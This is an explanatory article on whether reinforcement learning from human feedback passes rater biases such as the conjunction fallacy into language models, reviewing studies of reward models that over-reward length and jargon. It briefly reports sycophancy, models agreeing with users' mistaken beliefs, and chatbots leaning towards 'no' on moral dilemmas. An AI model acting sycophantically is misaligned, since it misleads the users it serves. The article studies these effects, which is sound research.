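# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback amplify systematic human judgment biases in a language model?

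## How do human judgments enter a language model, and what makes a judgment systematically wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Raters, usually paid, pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method suits goals nobody can write down as a formula, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

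Reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a person's choice as evidence of quality. Psychologists have long documented cases in which people's choices instead reflect mistakes that an experimenter can predict. If raters make such mistakes while comparing answers, training may pass them on to the model, which might even make them more often than the raters did. The mistakes discussed here are errors of judgment and reasoning about probability, evidence and choice. Social prejudice in language models is a separate subject.

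### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the best-known example. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They were then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% picked the feminist bank teller. Swapping the order of the two statements made no difference.

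That answer breaks a rule of probability. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 20 out of 1,000 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B, and breaking it is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people instead judge how well Linda matches a stereotype. When they asked another 88 students to rank the statements by resemblance, 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, which is a sensible ranking for that question.

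Suppose someone puts the Linda problem to a language model and it produces two answers. One says "bank teller", because feminist bank tellers are only some of the bank tellers. The other says "feminist bank teller", because that sounds more like Linda. A rater who shares the students' intuition chooses the second. The training set then gains a record of the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer, usually without the rater's reason.

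Tversky and Kahneman ran a very similar comparison decades earlier. They showed 58 students two written arguments, one from inclusion and one from resemblance, and asked which was more convincing; 65% chose resemblance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) turns problems of this kind into preference pairs. Each pair contains a *normative answer*, which a stated standard such as probability theory requires, and a *biased answer*, the specific wrong answer that a known human bias predicts. The *label bias rate*, or q, is the share of these comparisons in which raters prefer the biased answer. For Tversky and Kahneman's two arguments, q was 0.65.

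It would be a mistake to take any single value of q as a constant of human nature. Tversky and Kahneman tried one format after another in the hope of making the error go away:

| Respondents | Task | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | Tick the more probable statement | 85% |
| 119 undergraduates | Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
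| 58 undergraduates | Choose the more convincing of two arguments | 65% |
| 75 undergraduates | Rate, with the wording "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| 60 undergraduates | Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 36% |

On the same rating task, 36% of people with statistical training made the error, compared with 82% of those without it. Hiring raters who know statistics may not be enough, because the benefit depended on seeing the two statements side by side. When the statements were in a list of eight to be ranked, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science made the error, about the same as beginners. Practising physicians did no better with lists of symptoms from their own field, where the error rate averaged 91%. Reading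 two long answers, each with a doubtful probability claim deep in the text, is arguably closer to ranking the list of eight than to comparing the bare pair.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model passes through several stages of training, and people's judgments enter at more than one of them.

In *pretraining*, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting *base model* does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. People wrote most of the pretraining text, and it contains their reasoning errors. A model may therefore have picked up the conjunction fallacy before any rater compares its responses, so a bias in a finished model does not by itself show that RLHF caused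 it.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model learns to imitate example answers, with the same next-token objective as before, so that it replies to questions instead of extending them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. More recent recipes use around a million, mostly generated by other models. SFT involves no comparisons, but the model can still learn an error by imitating example answers that contain it. The resulting checkpoint is normally the *starting model* for what follows.

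The developer then collects comparisons. Raters see two answers, ideally from the starting model or a closely related one, and say which is better. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the response to A or B before training on it. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, perhaps because it is clearer, safer or less wrong. A rater who picks the resemblance answer to the Linda problem may have fallen for the fallacy or may simply have liked the friendlier tone, and the label is the same in both cases.

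The developer fits a *reward model* to these comparisons. This is typically a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for any prompt and answer. Training pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one, on the assumption that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. It could then score answers that no rater had read, which is the purpose of a reward model, but this could also extend a mistake shared by raters to new answers. A reward model that has learned to favour arguments from resemblance might favour them in a medical forecast as well as in a puzzle about Linda.

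In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the starting model. Nobody needs to read the answers during this step. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among the field's inherited assumptions that a higher measured reward corresponds to better behaviour. That assumption fails on the Linda problem if the reward model has learned the students' preference, because the worse answer then gets the higher score.

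*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Preference training* here means either method, since both start from the same human choices.

Besides collecting human comparisons, developers now have language models write preference labels or grade answers against a checklist, and for mathematics and code they often reward answers that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning stage used only automatic checks. Its developers preferred these to RLHF because every prompt in that stage had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might swamp the training signal. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human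 and model-written preference data is unknown for the newest leading models.

A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice version of the Linda problem, so a developer could train a model on it without human raters. Few requests for advice can be checked this way. If someone asks which of two business plans is likelier to succeed, the model may commit the conjunction fallacy in passing, and there is no answer key to check its response against. Using model-written labels would not obviously avoid human bias either, because the labelling model also learned from human text, and perhaps from human preferences.

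### Random error and systematic bias

Raters get tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong button. Suppose such slips give each rater an independent 20% chance of preferring a wrong answer to a right one. The majority vote of eleven raters would then be wrong only about 1% of the time. A reward model benefits similarly, because it fits one set of scores to many thousands of labels and the slips have no common pattern for it to learn.

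If eleven raters each have an 85% chance of choosing the feminist bank teller, like the students in the first row of the table, their majority is wrong about 99.7% of the time. Voting increases the error rate here because averaging removes disagreement between raters, and these raters mostly agree on the wrong answer. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 85%.

An error is systematic when its direction follows from the content of the question, however often it occurs. The statistically trained graduate students erred 36% of the time. If raters erred at that rate, most labels would still favour the normative answer, and a reward model that fitted them faithfully would score that answer higher, though by less than it should. A bias that produces wrong labels less than half the time therefore does not by itself teach the model that the wrong answer is better.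 The error rate alone also cannot show whether the errors are systematic, because a 20% error rate could come from carelessness or from a pull towards the stereotype. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a matched question without the stereotype.

The usual mathematics of reward learning does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Horter and colleagues point out that it typically assigns raters one fixed level of consistency and treats every departure from their true preferences as uniform noise. Under that assumption, if 85% of raters choose "feminist bank teller", their votes are strong evidence that it is the better answer.

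Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while model-written data is the reverse. This conflicts with the Linda example less than it seems to, because the rule compares two sources of labels across a whole training set. Linda-like comparisons could be rare enough that the rule holds on average but fails badly on them. In the same book, Lambert also warns that human preference data carries subtle biases, such as a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user.

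### What counts as the right answer

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman note that their standard, probability theory, constrains how one person's estimates relate to one another but doesn't determine the estimates themselves. In the Linda problem, two people with different knowledge may reasonably disagree about how likely it is that Linda works in a bank, but each should judge "bank teller" at least as probable as "feminist bank teller".

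Some dispute that the students broke the conjunction rule. In ordinary conversation, "Linda is a bank teller", placed next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist", can suggest that she is *not* a feminist, and on that reading the students made no error. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this objection with a rating task that removed the reason to read the statement that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. In the study of physicians, 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had taken a listed symptom to be one among possibly several, as the conjunction rule requires. The result from the version with written arguments is even harder to explain this way, because the valid argument included the explicit point that some bank tellers are not feminists and that Linda could be one of them.

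The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, which Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer held that the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect and overconfidence can largely disappear when the question asks about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. If he is right, wording can lower q, which is useful to know when writing instructions for raters. But the feminist bank teller would still not be the more probable option when the question asks about probability.

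For some biases, then, logic or probability theory convicts a single answer:

- **Conjunction fallacy:** judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone.
- **Base-rate neglect:** ignoring how common something is to begin with. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people, a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease, and far higher guesses are wrong.
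- **Belief bias:** accepting an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable, as in "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers".

Other biases show only when someone compares answers across two versions of a question:

- **Decoy effect:** switching between two options because of a third that is plainly worse than one of them.
- **Certainty effect:** giving extra weight to a sure thing, so that a preference between two gambles reverses when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor.
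- **Omission bias:** judging harm done by acting more severely than the same harm done by failing to act. Some moral theories defend the difference, so this counts as an error only against a standard that looks at outcomes alone.

Tests for language models draw on a longer list of biases. Researchers can use probability theory to identify wrong answers that reflect the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails because heads has come up several times), insensitivity to sample size (trusting a small sample as much as a large one) or the regression fallacy (inventing a cause for an extreme result's return to the average). They can also mark an answer wrong for the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with a project because of money already spent) if they accept the economist's standard that only future costs and benefits count. Detecting anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant starting number on an estimate)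 or a framing effect (a change of choice when only the description changes) requires comparing answers to two versions of a question. Detecting overconfidence, in the sense of being right less often than one's stated confidence implies, requires many answers, because a single wrong answer given with 90% confidence could be bad luck.

This difference carries over to training labels. An auditor can mark the label on a single Linda comparison wrong. With the decoy effect, there may be no wrong label to find, because a rater can defensibly prefer an answer recommending either the cheaper phone or the more expensive one. The bias is the shift in raters' preferences between prompts with the decoy and those without it, so a dataset that contains only one version could be heavily biased even if no individual label could be called wrong.

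## What would count as amplification?

Saying that preference training amplifies a bias requires a baseline to compare the trained model with, and researchers have used different baselines.

In machine learning, "amplification" first meant that a bias in the training data became stronger in the model's output. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to research on image recognition. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examines an example from that research, in which 70% of the training photographs that contained a keyboard showed a man, compared with 83% in the model's predictions. That research concerned social prejudice, but the definition applies to any bias.

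In *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tuning "amplifies" a bias when the tuned model shows more of it than the untuned model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also measures sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, against the model before preference training. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) instead compares finished chatbots with human participants.

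One model could be more biased than it was before tuning, less biased than its raters and about level with the public. Whether its bias counts as "amplified" would then depend on whose paper one had read. It is more useful to separate four claims, each of which asks for more evidence than the one before:

1. **Claim 1: the bias rises.** The model gives the biased answer more often after tuning than before. An equal or lower rate after tuning would count against this, provided the test had enough questions to detect a rise.
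2. **Claim 2: the rise occurs in preference training.** The rate goes up between the starting model and the preference-trained model. If the starting model already showed the whole rise, SFT would be responsible and the claim would fail.
3. **Claim 3: the direction of the labels causes the rise.** The same training with normative labels does not produce it. If the bias went up just as much with normative labels, the raters' mistakes would not be the explanation.
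4. **Claim 4: the model overshoots its raters.** The trained model gives the biased answer more often than the raters preferred it. A rate at or below the raters' own, on the same questions, would count against this.

Claim 2 is needed because a finished model has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues found higher bias scores in some models whose developers had used only SFT, so a gap in bias between a base model and a finished chatbot does not show that people's comparisons contributed to it.

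Claim 4 amounts to amplification only if the other three claims also hold. Suppose a starting model gives the biased answer 90% of the time, the raters prefer it 60% of the time, and the trained model gives it 80% of the time. The trained model is more biased than its raters, even though training reduced its bias.

### An invented example

A simplified example has 100 questions, each with one normative and one biased answer, and a model that always gives one or the other. The starting model gives the biased answer to 30 questions. Raters prefer the biased answer in 60% of comparisons (q = 0.60).

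Suppose the model gives the biased answer to 55 questions after preference training. Its rate has nearly doubled from 30%, so claim 1 holds. Claim 2 also holds, because the 30% is the starting model's rate, not the base model's. But the trained model is still a little less biased than the labels. Training has moved it towards its raters, as intended.

If the trained model instead gives the biased answer to 85 questions, it has gone 25 percentage points past its raters. That is overshoot.

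Neither result establishes claim 3. To test it, the developer would have to retrain the same starting model with the normative answer marked as preferred. If that model also ended at 55%, blaming the raters would be a mistake. Preference training might, for example, have made the model's answers shorter, and shorter answers might skip the step that avoids the error.

### What overshoot does and does not mean

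In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example of overshoot in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the trained model favors apples by 90% to 10%. They argue that a model should reproduce its raters' proportions, a standard they call preference matching.

Matching the raters' rate is a reasonable standard for matters of taste, but not for the Linda problem, where the correct rate of conjunction errors is zero. If raters break the conjunction rule 60% of the time, a model that matches them will also break it in 60% of its answers. Overshoot is therefore a poor measure of harm. A model with a 55% error rate that has not overshot its raters makes more errors than a model at 20% whose raters were at 10%.

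Overshoot also matters because, if it is possible, the raters' error rate is not an upper limit on the model's. A developer who found that raters prefer the biased answer 60% of the time could not assume that the model would be wrong at most 60% of the time.

The same exaggeration can also help. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, and training maximizes reward without keeping the model near its starting point, the model ends up giving that answer every time. This happens whether the majority is correct or biased. Raters who err 36% of the time, like Tversky and Kahneman's statistically trained students, could in principle produce a model that errs much less often than they do.

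An experiment has shown overshoot, though in an image classifier rather than a language model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad. When trained on the correct labels instead, the network was 96% accurate and its bias was about one percentage point. The human labels were therefore responsible for the larger bias, as claim 3 requires.

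Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise in the labels explained the difference, so they made two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% of the arrays labeled "more sad". They made one set by switching 3% of the correct labels, and the network trained on it had a bias of exactly 3 points. The other set was random apart from its slight lean towards "more sad", and the network trained on it answered "more sad" every time.

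An average label bias rate can hide this difference. In the invented example, the raters might be unanimous on every question and favor the biased answer on 60 of the 100, or they might split 60 to 40 in favor of the biased answer on every question. The average is 60% in both cases, but a model that always follows the majority would give 60 biased answers in the first case and 100 in the second. A test of claim 4 should therefore examine the labels for each question separately.

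Horter and colleagues came close to testing claims 3 and 4 in a language model, using labels they had deliberately biased. Their model gave the normative answer 42.4% of the time before training, 47.9% after training on an even split of biased and normative labels, and 1.8% after training on three biased labels for every normative one. Claim 3 requires a fully normative set rather than an even split, but a 46-point difference between otherwise identical training runs is hard to attribute to anything except the labels. The model trained on the three-to-one mix also became far more biased than its labels, 75% of which were biased. The experiment does not show that real raters' labels are biased enough to have the same effect.

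Overshoot can also arise after training, when software turns a model's probabilities into a single answer. Wang and Russakovsky found that the image model with the keyboards labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off for calling someone a man to make the two shares match, the overall measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, although the underlying model was unchanged.

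The corresponding choice for a language model is whether to sample answers in proportion to their probabilities or always to output the most likely text, as Itzhak and colleagues did with their tuned models. If a model assigns 60% probability to the biased answer, the second method produces that answer 100% of the time. Raters who preferred it 60% of the time would then appear to have been overshot by a model that in fact matches them perfectly. A fair test of claim 4 samples many answers or reads the probabilities directly. (A user of a product that always outputs the likeliest text does get the biased answer every time, of course, so the other figure is worth knowing too.)

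A single negative result would not rule out claim 4 either. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification in image classifiers varied with model size, strength of regularization, and length of training. A language model that is less biased than its raters is therefore good evidence about its own training recipe but weaker evidence about others.

### Comparing a model with the general public

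Cheung and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to four chatbots and to human participants. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, they asked some questions in two opposite forms, along the lines of "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to do this?" People's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the form averaged 4.6 percentage points. The chatbots' tendency to say "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

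This comparison is useful to anyone who wants moral advice from a chatbot, but it tests none of the four claims. It includes no measurement from before tuning, so it cannot show whether the bias increased, or at which stage. Nobody retrained the chatbots with different labels, and the participants were not the raters whose choices were used to train the chatbots.

In the invented example, preference training raises a model's rate of biased answers from 30% to 55%. If the general public gives the biased answer 70% of the time, the trained model looks rational by comparison, even though training nearly doubled its error rate. If the public's rate is 20%, the trained model appears to have amplified a human bias, but its rate was already above 20% before raters compared any of its answers.

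Claim 4 concerns raters' judgments, and the public's own answers can't stand in for them even if a developer recruits raters from the public. Answering a question and judging between two answers are different tasks. On the Linda problem, 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students gave the biased answer themselves, but only 65% of another group preferred the argument for it. A model that gave the biased answer 75% of the time would be less biased than the students who answered and more biased than those who judged.

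Comparisons across generations of models have a similar limitation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran prominent families of language models through experiments designed to document human biases. On tasks about preferences, responses became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, but on tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational responses. Newer models differ from older ones in size, pretraining text and much else, so neither trend isolates the effect of raters' choices.

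404 Media also quotes Cheung and colleagues suggesting that companies' fine-tuning introduced the chatbots' tendency to say "no". That would be a version of claim 1, and supporting it would require a measurement from before the fine-tuning.

### Accuracy and bias score

"More biased" can mean two things, which complicates testing Claim 1. The model may give more biased answers in total, or the element that can trigger the bias may have a larger effect on the model.

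Belief bias, for example, is different from being bad at logic. Itzhak and colleagues use this argument: all diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. They pair arguments like this one with *neutral* arguments of the same form about invented things such as "zint" and "thade", whose conclusions can't mislead by being believable. A model that can't do logic will wrongly call both kinds valid, while a model with belief bias will make the mistake more often when the conclusion is believable.

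The *bias score* is the difference between the two rates. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, a model chooses the response associated with the bias in 90% of cases when the misleading element is present and 70% when it is absent, so its score is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The table below applies the same measure to four invented models, each tested on equal numbers of the two kinds of invalid argument.

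| Model | Errors on neutral arguments | Errors on believable arguments | Overall accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Trained model A | 10% | 45% | 72.5% | 35 points |
| Trained model B | 10% | 60% | 65% | 50 points |
| Trained model C | 50% | 55% | 47.5% | 5 points |

Model B is the clearest case of a bias getting worse. It makes more errors on believable arguments than the starting model, and its bias score is five times as high. Its overall accuracy still rose by 10 points because it improved so much on neutral arguments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the increase in bias.

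Model A is harder to classify. It makes fewer mistakes than the starting model on both kinds of argument, so its users are better off. But it has learned a good deal of logic that it mostly fails to apply when the conclusion sounds true. Its bias score has risen even though it gives fewer biased answers, so it would be misleading to describe it as either simply more biased or better in every respect.

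Model C's bias score has halved because the model has become worse at neutral arguments, which narrows the gap. Itzhak and colleagues ran into this problem with two sizes of Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned model. The larger model had the lower bias score for invalid arguments, even though it accepted more of the believable ones than the smaller model did, because it also accepted many more of the neutral ones.

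A very low score can even mean that a model is ignoring the question. One base model in the same study, GPT-3's DaVinci, chose the last product listed almost every time. It showed no human-like decoy effect only because the products' prices and quality hardly affected its choice. Almost any tuning that made such a model respond to the question's content would give it a chance to show the bias.

Higher accuracy also accompanied higher bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. Participants classified 63% of the arrays of faces correctly, with a bias of 3 points. The network trained on their answers classified 66% correctly, with a bias of 15 points. Itzhak and colleagues likewise saw accuracy and bias scores rise together across three GPT models.

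A test of claim 1 for belief bias or the conjunction fallacy should report the error rates for both kinds of question and the difference between them. In the decoy effect, neither choice is wrong in itself, so a test can rely only on the bias score.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Which of two increases in the rate of biased answers is larger can depend on the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 1% to 5% (10 versus 4), but the second rise makes biased answers five times as common, compared with 1.2 times for the first.

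The main alternative to percentage points is *log-odds*. The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds rise without limit as the probability approaches 100% and fall without limit as it approaches 0%. The rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and the rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65.

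Log-odds suit this subject because of how preference training works in theory. If there are two possible answers, training adds an amount to the log-odds that depends on the difference in their rewards and on the optimisation strength, but not on how often the model gave each answer before training. The same change in log-odds can therefore produce very different changes in percentage points. The next table shows the effect of adding exactly 1 to the log-odds of a biased answer.

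| Rate before | Rate after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 53.8% | 23.8 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

Shapira and colleagues give a formula in which the change in the rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the rate before training. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2% or 98%. So when the starting model nearly always gives the same answer, training barely changes the rate, even if the reward model has learned a strong bias.

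The two scales always give the same result for whether a single rate rose or fell, and for whether a model is above or below its raters. They can differ on which of two changes was larger. Suppose SFT raises a model's rate from 2% to 10% and preference training raises it from 10% to 25%. Preference training caused the larger increase in percentage points (15 versus 8), but SFT caused the larger increase in log-odds (1.69 versus 1.10). Claim 2 holds on either scale because the rate rose during preference training, but a claim that preference training was the main cause would hold only in percentage points.

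Bias scores are more fragile, because each is a difference between two rates. For example, a model might give the biased answer to 50% of neutral questions and 65% of questions that invite the bias before training, then to 5% and 15% after it. The bias score has fallen from 15 points to 10, but the gap in log-odds has almost doubled, from 0.62 to 1.21. Researchers with the same data could therefore report either that training reduced the bias or that it increased it, so they should choose a scale before seeing the results.

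Percentage points are better for telling users how many more wrong answers to expect. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly training affected different biases or models, but they become unreliable when the rate of biased answers is near 0% or 100%. With 50 questions, going from 25 biased answers to 26 adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while going from one to two adds 0.71 and going from none to one adds an infinite amount.

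Changing the scale also cannot fix a test in which the measured choice rate starts near its maximum. Without a decoy, the larger Flan-T5 model chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy meant to make that product more attractive could hardly raise the rate. The bias score was −0.18 because the model sometimes switched to the decoy, which cost even more.

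## Do preference labels contain systematic errors, and do reward models learn them?

Researchers have looked for systematic errors by comparing the judgments of raters and reward models with a more careful standard. They have found some large effects, but nearly all concern how an answer is written. There is much less evidence on errors of reasoning.

### Factual errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of what raters overlook. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts also told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers, who never saw these instructions, marked the answers for factual errors and six other faults. The researchers then carefully checked a sample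 of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Share crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, and at less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. If they had only been careless, they would have missed about the same proportion of errors whatever the tone, so this is a systematic error.

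The effect sizes are rough because the 300 checked answers were spread over five conditions, including two that varied the complexity of the language, which leaves about 60 for each. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. That could explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

Lack of time may have contributed. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking both for seven kinds of fault. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters with better incentives might do better.

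In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. That effect may be small partly because crowdworkers missed errors, not just because raters care little about facts. The estimate relied on errors that crowdworkers had noticed, and the later experiment showed that they miss most factual errors.

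As an attention check, the researchers also included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked the misplaced answers as more factually wrong and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt and the researchers had told them to judge each fault separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments. Psychologists call this judgment bias the halo effect.

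### Answer pairs that differ in one feature

Raters in the same study gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because longer answers often contain more information. To test whether a reward model gives higher scores for length itself, a researcher needs two answers that differ in length and as little else as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, constructed such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For length, the procedure was as follows:

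1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites its answer to make it longer, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the long version to make it shorter again.
4. The researchers compare the long rewrite with the short rewrite and discard the original answer.
5. Reward models score both rewrites, and three people say which they prefer.

The researchers used a second rewrite because GPT-4o may also change other things, for instance by smoothing the prose. If they had compared the long version with the original, the smoother prose might have affected a reward model's score. Two rewrites are more likely to share the same side effects.

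The study used 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority vote of the three people as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions required knowledge of language research. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data, scored the pairs.

The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, averaged over the five features (random choice would give 50%). The rate was only about 15% for lists, which people preferred and reward models scored higher, but it was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness.

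The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. Two judges who picked the jargon version independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority at least that often, so their choices on jargon were essentially no help in predicting people's.

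Part of the 39.4% comes from people disagreeing with one another. The agreement rate Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing at random between two answers would agree on one in four, although a "tie" option makes that comparison inexact. No reward model could have closely matched judgments this inconsistent. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable because it pools all the pairs.

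The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three commercial language models that have since been superseded, as judges. Their judgments also conflicted with people's, most of all on length and vagueness. Using a language model instead of human raters may therefore replace the raters' errors with different ones.

### Did the reward models exaggerate a pattern in their data?

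To see where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When one answer was a list and the other was not, the label favoured the list 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. In their rewritten pairs, the correlation between an answer having a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They take this as a sign that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the labels into strong preferences.

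The figures for individual features support that conclusion less well than the averages do. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training labels, but people who judged the rewritten pairs chose lists about as often as the reward models did. This is likely because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides formatting, and those differences often determine which answer is chosen. When formatting is almost the only difference, a mild preference for lists can determine nearly every choice, for a person as well as for a reward model.

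This comparison shows no sign that the reward models exaggerated a preference for jargon. They chose the jargon version in 47.5% of rewritten pairs, below the 54.4% in the training labels. They differed from people only because people mostly disliked jargon when they saw it on its own.

The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to explain. The correlation between length and choice was about the same in the training labels as among the people who judged the rewritten pairs, and those people leaned towards shorter answers. A simple bias towards longer answers in the labels therefore doesn't account for the preference. The reward models may have learned that length is a good sign in certain kinds of answer and applied this too widely, or the preference may come from the language models they were built from.

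Bharadwaj and colleagues did not retrain the reward models on labels without the imbalance, so their study does not establish claim 3.

It is also unclear how well the 65.5% describes human raters. The paper treats the Skywork labels as human choices, but Skywork merges several existing datasets, and such collections can include labels generated by models.

The best-supported result is that a reward model can give a surface feature much more weight than people do. It can therefore reward biased judgments that its raters would have rejected. Even if raters reliably preferred the normative answer in the Linda problem, a reward model might still score the other answer higher because it was longer or sounded more technical.

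### Correcting a reward model with counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the unwanted preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the other answer marked as better. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these *counterfactual examples* for each feature reduced the average rate of conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

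| Feature | Change in rate of conflict with the human majority | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The small rises for lists and agreement may reflect overcorrection, because the reward models initially favoured these features no more than people did.

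After the correction for length, the reward models chose the longer answer about 15 percentage points less often, which brought them much closer to people's overall rate. Yet they disagreed with people on nearly as many pairs as before. The correction reduced their preference for long answers in general without making them much better at identifying when the extra length was worthwhile. Matching raters' average rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned their judgment.

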